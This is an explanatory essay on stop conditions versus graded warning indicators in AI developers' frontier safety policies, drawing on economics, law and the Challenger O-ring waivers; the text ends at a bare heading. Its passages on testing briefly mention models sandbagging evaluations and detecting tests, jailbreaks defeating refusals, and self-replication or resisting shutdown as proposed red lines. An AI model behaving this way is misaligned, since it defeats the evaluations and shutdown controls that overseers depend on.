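# Bright-line prohibitions and graded warning indicators in AI developers' risk policies

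## Stop conditions and warning indicators: what the two kinds of rule are

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they intend to keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Two kinds of rule appear repeatedly in these policies. A stop condition, which many people call a bright line or a red line, forbids a company from training a model, releasing it or taking some other step once a stated condition holds. A warning indicator is a measurement that requires the company to run more tests, hold a review or monitor the model more closely, but does not itself forbid anything. A rule against releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be a stop condition. A rule that a high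 score on a chemistry exam leads to a laboratory study would make the score a warning indicator.

### The dangers and the tests for them

Most frameworks start from a short list of feared events. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the three most common: a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a model automates cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model does AI research as well as a human expert and so speeds up AI development. Some developers also test whether a model could copy itself from server to server, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive the company that built it.

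The weapons case shows the reasoning best. Many people who might want such a weapon lack the training to make one and have no expert to ask. A model that could stand in for the expert would let more people try. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the best models of the time probably could not do this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A "cannot rule out" finding is weaker than a finding that the model is dangerous, because the developer states only that its evidence does not place the model below the line.

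Such findings follow from the way the tests work. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. In the ideal experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment, researchers would give determined people without relevant training some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it by having volunteers work on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Comparisons of people with and without the model, called uplift studies, are slow and fairly expensive, so most testing relies on cheaper methods, such as written biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task.

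A low score on an easy test is decent evidence of safety, because a model that fails such a test is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer must then either run a harder test or concede that it cannot rule the danger out.

Scores can also mislead. A model may do better with other prompts, further training or more tools than the testers gave it, so serious evaluations try to draw out its full ability. It may score well because it memorised similar questions during training. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Developers can address some of this uncertainty with a buffer, which means acting when tests put a model near the dangerous level rather than waiting for proof that it is there. Google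 DeepMind does this with alert thresholds, which are test scores set below the danger level.

Safeguards are measures a developer takes to make a capable model less risky. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, limit access to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. All of these can fail. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of prompting that get around the refusals, and anyone who steals the weights may be able to train the refusals away. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but Bengio and colleagues still describe the success rate as relatively high.

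Residual risk is the risk that a developer judges to remain once its safeguards are in place. To argue that this risk is low enough, the developer may write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whether a rule refers to capability or to residual risk matters a good deal, because a rule about capability can take effect on the day of the test, while a rule about residual risk takes effect only after the developer has tried its safeguards and someone, usually the developer itself, has judged them inadequate.

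### From ARC Evals to Seoul

ARC Evals, which announced its new name, METR, in December 2023, had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September. Anthropic had released the first policy of this type a few days earlier with the group's help, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts.

ARC Evals asked developers to settle five things in advance: which observed abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the developer needs, how it will test for early signs of danger, what it will do if a model passes the limit before the protections are ready, and how outsiders can check that it keeps these commitments. In its bioweapons example, a developer that could not stop users from getting weapons help from the model would have to withhold it even from its own staff. A developer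 that could not protect the weights would have to secure them as well as it could and avoid building more models with that ability until its security improved.

Policy writers came to call this structure an if-then commitment. Its stop condition is that if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Part of its appeal was political. People who expected dangerous models soon could support the commitment because it would take effect soon, and people who thought the danger remote could support it because it would require little of them beyond testing. METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough, and presented them as a first step and a testbed for regulation.

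Governments took up the idea quickly. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, prepared for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. Under this practice, developers would set risk thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. OpenAI published its own framework that December.

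At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies adopted the idea jointly. The copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a framework before the following summit in France and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds.

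This is an explicit stop condition, and it covers development as well as release. But much of its force depends on choices left to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and assesses its own residual risk. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the agreement did not include any.

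By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and both in six. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions, and Cohere, which signed the Seoul commitments, had neither.

### The parts of a clause

To judge how strictly a clause binds a company, it helps to ask what the company measures, who measures it, what level counts, what follows, who may grant an exception and who may amend the text. Counting a policy's stop conditions doesn't show this. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a short clause of each kind. Under its warning indicator clause, the company screens its most advanced models and "triggers deeper assessment if leading indicators are observed". Under its stop condition, if the company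 identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards can address the risk. The entry on executives below comes from the first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same pause sentence.

| Part | Warning indicator: the screening | Stop condition: the pause |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Scores on public-style benchmarks of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering | The risk that remains after safeguards, rated low, medium, high or critical |
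| Who measures | The company | The company, with qualified outsiders where its own experts think it appropriate |
| Level that counts | "Frontier capabilities" | A risk that the company cannot "sufficiently" mitigate |
| Response | A deeper assessment, with a pause, review or safeguards "as appropriate" | A pause in development and deployment |
| Who may grant an exception | The clause names nobody | The clause names nobody, but executives or their delegates decide whether the safeguards are adequate for release |
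| Who may amend | The company | The company |

Suppose a model in training improves sharply at scientific reasoning. The screening leads to the deeper assessment, and the assessors conclude that the model would meaningfully help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known chemical weapon. In Microsoft's scheme, that is a "high" rating, so the model is subject to "further review" and to safety and security measures before release. Engineers add refusal training and monitoring, and the assessors rate the model again. If the new rating is "medium", the team can recommend deployment. Under the 2025 text, the team must also argue in its recommendation that the model's marginal benefits outweigh its residual risk. The pause applies only if the rating cannot be lowered.

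The pause is a firm commitment with a loosely defined trigger. The framework says the company "will pause", but "sufficiently" is open to judgment, because the aim is to keep risk at an "acceptable" level and the company's own executives make the final decision on whether a model has reached it. The screening is nearly the opposite, with a fixed schedule and an optional halt. It takes place during initial training, after it, after later refinement, before deployment and then at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities must go on to the deeper assessment. Microsoft writes that the screening also allows for a pause, a review and new safeguards "as appropriate", so these steps are permitted but not required. The "high" rating falls in between. It has a written definition and always has a consequence, but part of that consequence is a review whose outcome is open.

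The comparison by Bengio and colleagues shows that other developers combine the parts differently. NVIDIA scores its models from one to five, and a five requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. This rule forbids no act outright, but needing consent from outside the product team may restrain a company more than a prohibition that the product team interprets for itself. Amazon will not publicly deploy a model above its thresholds without "appropriate" mitigation, so its rule depends largely on what counts as appropriate. Naver, a South Korean company, does not deploy systems that it rates as high risk, which makes the rating the deciding step.

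It is hard to set a threshold that is both exact and meaningful. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies the options. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, and Microsoft used one in 2025 to screen any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. But a smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one harmless. Risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, come closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use such limits, supported by long accident records that AI lacks. Most developers use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and some use outcome thresholds, which describe the harm it must not make possible.

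Capability thresholds are mostly written in words that are open to interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists objected early on to phrases such as "substantially increase the risk". Reasonable people will differ on what such phrases mean, and a company facing expensive safeguards has a motive to interpret them in its own favor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still found commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promise. Under the paper's scoring, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

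Exceptions have been part of the design from the start. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might reserve the right to continue past its limit if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. This is an early competitor clause, which makes one developer's limits depend on what others do. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

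Readers most easily overlook amendments, since an amended clause can keep its most quotable sentence. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Microsoft left the pause unchanged and added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. It also replaced its promise to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months with a promise to repeat it after "material changes" to a deployed model's risk profile. The less intensive benchmark screening still runs every six months, but the timing of the deeper assessment now depends on a judgement about what is material, rather than on a deadline that anyone could check.

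## The arguments for firm limits and for graded indicators

### Promises that become expensive to keep

A developer that adopts a stop condition promises to stop at a point when stopping will be expensive. By then the company has trained the model and spent the money, and it may have told customers when to expect the release. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why such promises tend to fail even when everyone is honest. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they foresee that once the houses exist, defences will be worth their cost and the government will build them. The government's plan was the best one when it was announced but not after people had acted, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

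A promise to pause has the same structure. Most of its benefits come before the dangerous model exists, because the promise gives the company's engineers a reason to build safeguards in time and may persuade rivals or lawmakers to adopt the same limit. When the model arrives, the company has already had those benefits, and it weighs what it would lose by pausing against the risk from this one model. It can usually find a respectable argument for going ahead. If rivals and lawmakers expect this, the promise doesn't influence them.

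Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules and make those rules slow to change. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and war, had already shown in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options. If an army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy can see that it can no longer retreat. By Schelling's standard, a limit that a company writes, interprets and can amend whenever it likes is a weak commitment. A law, a contract or a licence would bind the company more tightly, because somebody else would have to agree to the change.

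The argument against binding commitments is that circumstances change. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer, which is roughly the reason Anthropic gave in 2026 for dropping its commitment to pause. Graded indicators can also have some credibility. A company has little reason to break a promise to run a test, publish the score and hold a review, because keeping it requires little sacrifice. But the review must still end in a decision about release, and the company will again be tempted to release the model despite the risk, without a prior commitment that forbids it.

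### Rules, standards and who applies them

Legal scholars have debated a related choice, between rules and standards, for decades. A traffic law can set a limit of 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or require drivers to travel at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, whereas a court decides what a standard required after the event. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to study situations that may never arise. Standards take more work to use because every driver has to guess what they mean and every court has to work it out.

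Suppose that writing a rule costs *F* more than writing a standard, and that each application of the rule costs *s* less. Over *n* applications, the rule is cheaper if *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, like driving, while standards suit rare or varied conduct.

By this reasoning, frontier AI seems suited to standards. Few companies build frontier models, each model differs from the last, and nobody knows how to state exactly how much help with biology is too much. Someone who can consider all the evidence about a model will avoid some of the mistakes she would make if she had to follow a fixed score.

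The analogy with traffic fails in two ways. Courts can apply a standard after the event because most bad driving does limited harm and the threat of a penalty keeps most drivers careful. But a company could not compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. A traffic judge also has no stake in the case, whereas a developer usually judges its own model, and a vague standard lets it judge leniently. Experts share this worry. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The proposal that AI companies alone should set the thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43.

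Stop conditions and warning indicators can each take the form of either a rule or a standard, in Kaplow's sense. Microsoft's promise to pause if it cannot "sufficiently mitigate" a risk is a stop condition in the form of a standard, since someone has to decide at the time what is sufficient. A fixed benchmark score that triggers a laboratory study would be a warning indicator in the form of a rule. Much of what people like about bright lines, such as their predictability and how easily outsiders can check them, comes from the exact wording of the trigger, and a warning indicator can be worded just as exactly.

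### Goodhart's law and crowding under the line

Exact triggers have their own weakness, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is the popular version of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. Schuett and colleagues found fairly strong agreement, averaging 1.20, that AI thresholds are open to this problem.

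Firm limits often lead to crowding just below the line. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has an unusual number of firms with 49 employees because a set of labour regulations begins at 50. Limits on computing power can prompt the same response. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer can stay under a threshold like that by cleaning its data or training more efficiently, with little loss of ability in the model.

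A developer that stays under the threshold by training more efficiently need not be cheating. Efficient training saves money, so companies would pursue it even without a threshold, but it still makes the threshold less meaningful. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, has published work on this wider problem under the name "governance misspecification". It occurs when lawmakers base a rule on a proxy for what they care about, and careless drafting or new technology causes the proxy to stop tracking it.

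A company has less reason to game a warning indicator than a firm limit, because crossing the indicator triggers a review instead of blocking a product. It is also harder to hold down scores on ten indicators than on one. However, a company can game the review too, by choosing the reviewers or presenting evidence selectively, and outsiders will have trouble noticing. They can more easily spot a company gaming a firm limit, for example when a series of its models all score 49 against a limit of 50.

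### A worked example

Suppose a test measures dangerous ability on a scale where danger begins at 50. A model's score equals its true ability plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5, so about two scores in three fall within 5 points of the truth. Assume also that the developer knows this standard deviation and that the errors in separate tests are independent.

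If a developer must stop when a model scores 50, a model whose true ability is exactly 50 will be missed half the time. Lowering the trigger to 40 cuts that to 2.3 percent, because the score would have to fall two standard deviations, or 10 points, below the true value. The lower trigger also causes more false alarms. A harmless model with a true ability of 35 would score above 40 about 16 percent of the time, and a harmless model at 45 would do so 84 percent of the time. A company that had to stop at 40 would hold back many safe models, which is a good reason to make the lower trigger an alert that leads only to a review.

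Suppose the reviewers wrongly clear 30 percent of the dangerous models that reach them, whatever the score. The alert misses 2.3 percent of models with a true ability of 50, and the reviewers clear 30 percent of the rest, so about 32 percent get through. An alert followed by review is therefore better than a bare line at 50 for a borderline model, but far worse for a plainly dangerous one. A model with a true ability of 60 scores below 50 only 2.3 percent of the time, but the reviewers still clear it 30 percent of the time. The two arrangements perform equally well at a true ability of about 52.5.

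A company can also use both graded indicators and a firm limit, with an alert at a score of 40, a review between 40 and 50, and a stop at 50 that the reviewers cannot overrule.

| Arrangement | Dangerous model at 50 gets through | Dangerous model at 60 gets through | Harmless model at 45 stopped on its score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50 | 50% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Stop at 40 | 2.3% | under 0.01% | 84% |
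| Alert at 40, then review | 32% | 30% | 0% (84% go to review) |
| Alert at 40, review, and stop at 50 | 17% | 0.7% | 16% (another 68% go to review) |

The combination does better than a stop at 50 on both dangerous models. It stops no more harmless models on score alone, but it sends many to review, and reviewers will hold some of them back. These results depend heavily on the 30 percent figure, which is invented. Real reviewers would probably catch a model that scores 60 more often than one that scores 50, and they might do worse than 30 percent when a launch date is approaching.

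A developer can raise its chance of passing by running several tests and reporting only the best result. A model with a true score of 55 falls below the threshold of 50, and so passes, on a single test 16 percent of the time. The chance that it stays above 50 on all three of three tests is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.60, so a developer that reports only the lowest score passes about 40 percent of the time. If the rule required the developer to average the three scores, it would pass about 4 percent of the time. A clause that sets a threshold without specifying how many times the developer may test, and which results count, therefore omits something as important as the threshold.

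In practice, tests that share questions also share errors, so averaging two or three of them removes less error than the example assumes. The developer may also not know how large the error is. If the standard deviation is really 10, the alert at 40 misses a model at 50 about 16 percent of the time instead of 2.3 percent. And if the testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model recognises the test and holds back, every score comes out too low and averaging does not help.

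### Drift

Schelling described a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water, and who disobeys in steps too small to be worth a quarrel. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not really going in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he starts wading, at first without going any deeper.

Case-by-case review of AI models can also loosen a standard gradually. Suppose that reviewers compare each new model with the last one they approved and accept a score one point higher. After ten releases, the accepted score has risen from 40 to 50, although no single decision looked like a change of policy. To raise a written limit from 40 to 50, the company has to edit the document, and critics can compare the two versions. The company may still loosen its limit, but it has to do so in public and will probably have to give a reason.

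This argument supports exact wording and published revisions more than it supports prohibitions. A stop condition that depends on whether safeguards are "adequate" can loosen without any edit, as people get used to weaker safeguards. In a published policy, a numerical threshold that triggers a warning is as hard to change unnoticed as one that triggers a stop.

Some loosening is also justified. If ten models in succession score 45 and turn out to be harmless, reviewers have good reason to worry less about that score. A company that faces a long halt for what its staff consider a bad reason has a motive to repeal a firm limit entirely, when a more flexible policy would have let it make one exception and keep the rest. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has learned from evidence or grown impatient if it wrote down in advance what evidence would justify moving the limit. Without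 such a record, it could publish much the same explanation in either case.

### Drawing a line before anyone knows where the danger begins

The worked example was set up so that danger starts at 50, but in practice nobody knows where it starts. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which level of ability (1.13), and that, for many of the harms, experts lack an agreed account of how they would come about (1.06). A line set too low holds up harmless models and people stop taking it seriously, while with a line set too high, a company can release a dangerous model and truthfully say that it kept to its policy.

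One response is to set the line early and leave room for error. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, summarise work at the University of California, Berkeley, on "intolerable" risk thresholds in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They want thresholds with adequate margins of safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set them, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. If a model comes close to an intolerable threshold, they argue, the response plan must include refusing to release it. They use the Seoul commitments' definition, under which a risk is intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a model with good safeguards could still be released. The approach fits some of their categories better than others. A threshold can try to prevent a discrete event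 such as the use of a weapon, but it is less obvious where to draw a single line for discrimination and economic disruption, which accumulate.

A safety margin puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the numerical example, a company that must stop at 40 in effect has to show, with about 98 percent confidence, that its model is below 50. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Western and Chinese scientists agreed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), would explicitly require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Because today's tests are so noisy, a strict reading of that demand would hold back many harmless models, and anyone who supports it has to accept that.

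In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss thresholds defined by risk. Such a threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The three consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to the harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the long run, they think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable. The advantage of this scheme is that a company has a reason for where it sets each capability threshold. When new evidence shows that an ability is more or less dangerous than people thought, the company can recalculate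 the threshold instead of bargaining over it.

Schelling offered a different defence of firm lines, which does not require them to be in exactly the right place. In the Second World War the main powers refrained from using gas on the battlefield against each other. Schelling argued that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivals can settle on a line like that because it marks a natural break. A few proposed AI limits have this quality, such as a rule that no AI system may launch nuclear weapons. But "substantially" helping somebody to make a weapon is a matter of degree, so there is no natural place to draw the early line.

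### What the experts agreed on

The survey by Schuett and colleagues at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD is the best available guide to how widely people hold these positions. It ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. The team invited 379 people, 268 from an OECD network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 44 percent took part. About 31 percent of respondents worked in the United States, 16 percent in the United Kingdom and 14 percent in France, and no single sector dominated. All questions were optional, and only about 115 people answered the later ones.

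Schuett and colleagues defined a red line more narrowly than most people do, as a level of ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. Their definition of a capability threshold took safeguards into account. The averages show how much respondents supported each kind of limit.

| Statement | Average (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
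| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The experts thus favoured a pause in response to red lines and closer scrutiny in response to risk estimates. They were evenly balanced on whether a risk estimate should trigger an automatic ban, which the paper attributes mainly to the unreliability of current estimates. But the support for pausing at red lines is weaker evidence than it looks, because once a questionnaire has defined an ability as unacceptable regardless of safeguards, agreeing that the company should stop comes close to agreeing with the definition. Deciding which abilities belong in that class is harder. The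 more general statement that capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development averaged only 0.50 and divided respondents more than almost any other statement.

Respondents also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), which the authors took to mean frequently updated. These two aims are in tension. Frequent updates correct thresholds that people set in ignorance, but each update is also an opportunity for drift.

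Forty-five people took part in a public consultation with open-ended questions, which the team ran alongside the survey. Three of them are also among the survey's named respondents. Participants were divided on how appropriate thresholds based on computing power are, and 26 thought that these should complement other kinds of threshold and not stand alone. Three named self-replication as a red line. For systems that exceed a threshold, the most common suggestion was continuous monitoring with testing, from 15 participants. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good tool, and the team acknowledges that it may have implied that they are.

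### The campaign for international red lines

The most prominent supporters of firm limits want governments to set them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It appeared in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its annual session. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, and the campaign's site now lists more than 300. They include former heads of state, Nobel laureates and people in the AI industry, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

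The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on things "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", which is stricter than the Seoul wording. It leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats and offers only examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as delegating nuclear launch decisions to it or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system can do, such as replicating itself without human authorisation or continuing to run after humans have lost control of it and tried to shut it down.

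Leaving the lines open made it easier for people to sign, but postponed the problems of specification and ignorance to the negotiations. The organisers answer that red lines are the minimum states can agree on, and point to treaties that rivals concluded during the Cold War, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. They want any AI treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee it. In Schelling's terms, such a treaty would take control of the limit away from the companies it binds. It would also meet the objection that a company that pauses alone only helps its rivals.

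The campaign's organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Instead, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement without binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that discussions of AI at the G7 summit, which the campaign had named as another route, centred on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure.

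Support grew in September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines, and that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The US position was a large obstacle. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records the remark and a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents.

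On 9 November, nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to sharing information about incidents and early signs of serious harm. Almost all of these commitments concern warning indicators. The closest to a stop condition is the developers' promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training, but the declaration doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company would have to use them. CeSIA said the text lacks force, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

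By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted by the end of the year. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. Even if governments meet his timetable, the framework could arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline. He asked for common baselines, methods of evaluation and safeguards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and governments could agree on all of these without prohibiting anything.

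## Three earlier limits outside AI: shuttle seals, euro-area deficits and bank capital

Governments had hard limits in space flight, public finance and banking long before anyone proposed them for AI, and official inquiries recorded what happened when those limits became hard to keep. A NASA manager waived a formal launch constraint on the space shuttle six times in six months. European finance ministers declined to enforce the euro area's deficit limit against its two largest economies. American bank regulators mostly did what the law required, but the deposit insurance fund still lost tens of billions of dollars.

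### The shuttle's O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring was supposed to hold the gas in, and the secondary ring was a backup. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected that hot gas would never touch either ring. But on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident found that managers responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. They never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved.

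By the end of 1982 the joint also broke a written rule. NASA required most of the shuttle's systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed. Tests had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could lift the backup ring away from the metal. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, accepted that the backup might not work and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA headquarters waived the fail-safe requirement the following March, a week before the next launch. Two officials said in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, although the man who signed it denied any connection. Several managers continued to assume that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

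After another flight damaged two joints in February 1984, Thiokol quantified the tolerance. Its engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. Based on that margin of about 5 percent, Marshall recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches".

Meanwhile, Thiokol and NASA were making the damage more common. They had raised the air pressure used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Hot gas then came through the holes in narrow jets. At the joints near the rocket nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after one pressure increase and to 88 percent after the next. Engineers at both organizations knew of the connection, but they wanted to be sure that each joint passed its leak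 check.

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched in April. Erosion had removed 0.171 inches of the primary ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the ring had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but it was eroded too. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on that flight. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for every flight that followed.

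The number of waivers depends on whether one includes Challenger. Six missions flew after the constraint was imposed and before Challenger's last launch, and the commission counted six consecutive waivers. Mulloy testified that the constraint was still in effect for Challenger and that he had waived it again, which would make seven, but the commission found no record of that. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, though nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Because of it, the constraint did not come up in Challenger's flight review.

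NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Four of the six flights under waiver had come back with eroded rings.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off the next morning at 36 degrees. It broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. Nobody had worked out how often the rings were damaged at different temperatures across all the earlier flights. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had suffered heat damage to the rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The managers had looked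 only at the flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature.

Mulloy had imposed the constraint because of a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, which connected two of the booster's cases. He had never placed a separate constraint on the field joints, although Thiokol's engineers thought their backup rings were less dependable than those in the nozzle joints. Enforcing the existing constraint would still have grounded the whole shuttle.

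Waiting would have delayed the shuttle program and perhaps weakened NASA's political support. One Thiokol engineer estimated that some of the permanent repairs would take several years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes that NASA had sped up its launch schedule and watched its costs to keep its funding. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) quotes a booster manager who recalled spending far more time on faulty parachutes than on the seals. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive reusable booster at sea, whereas eroded seals "didn't have serious economic consequences". The accident grounded the shuttle until September 1988.

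### What a launch constraint meant

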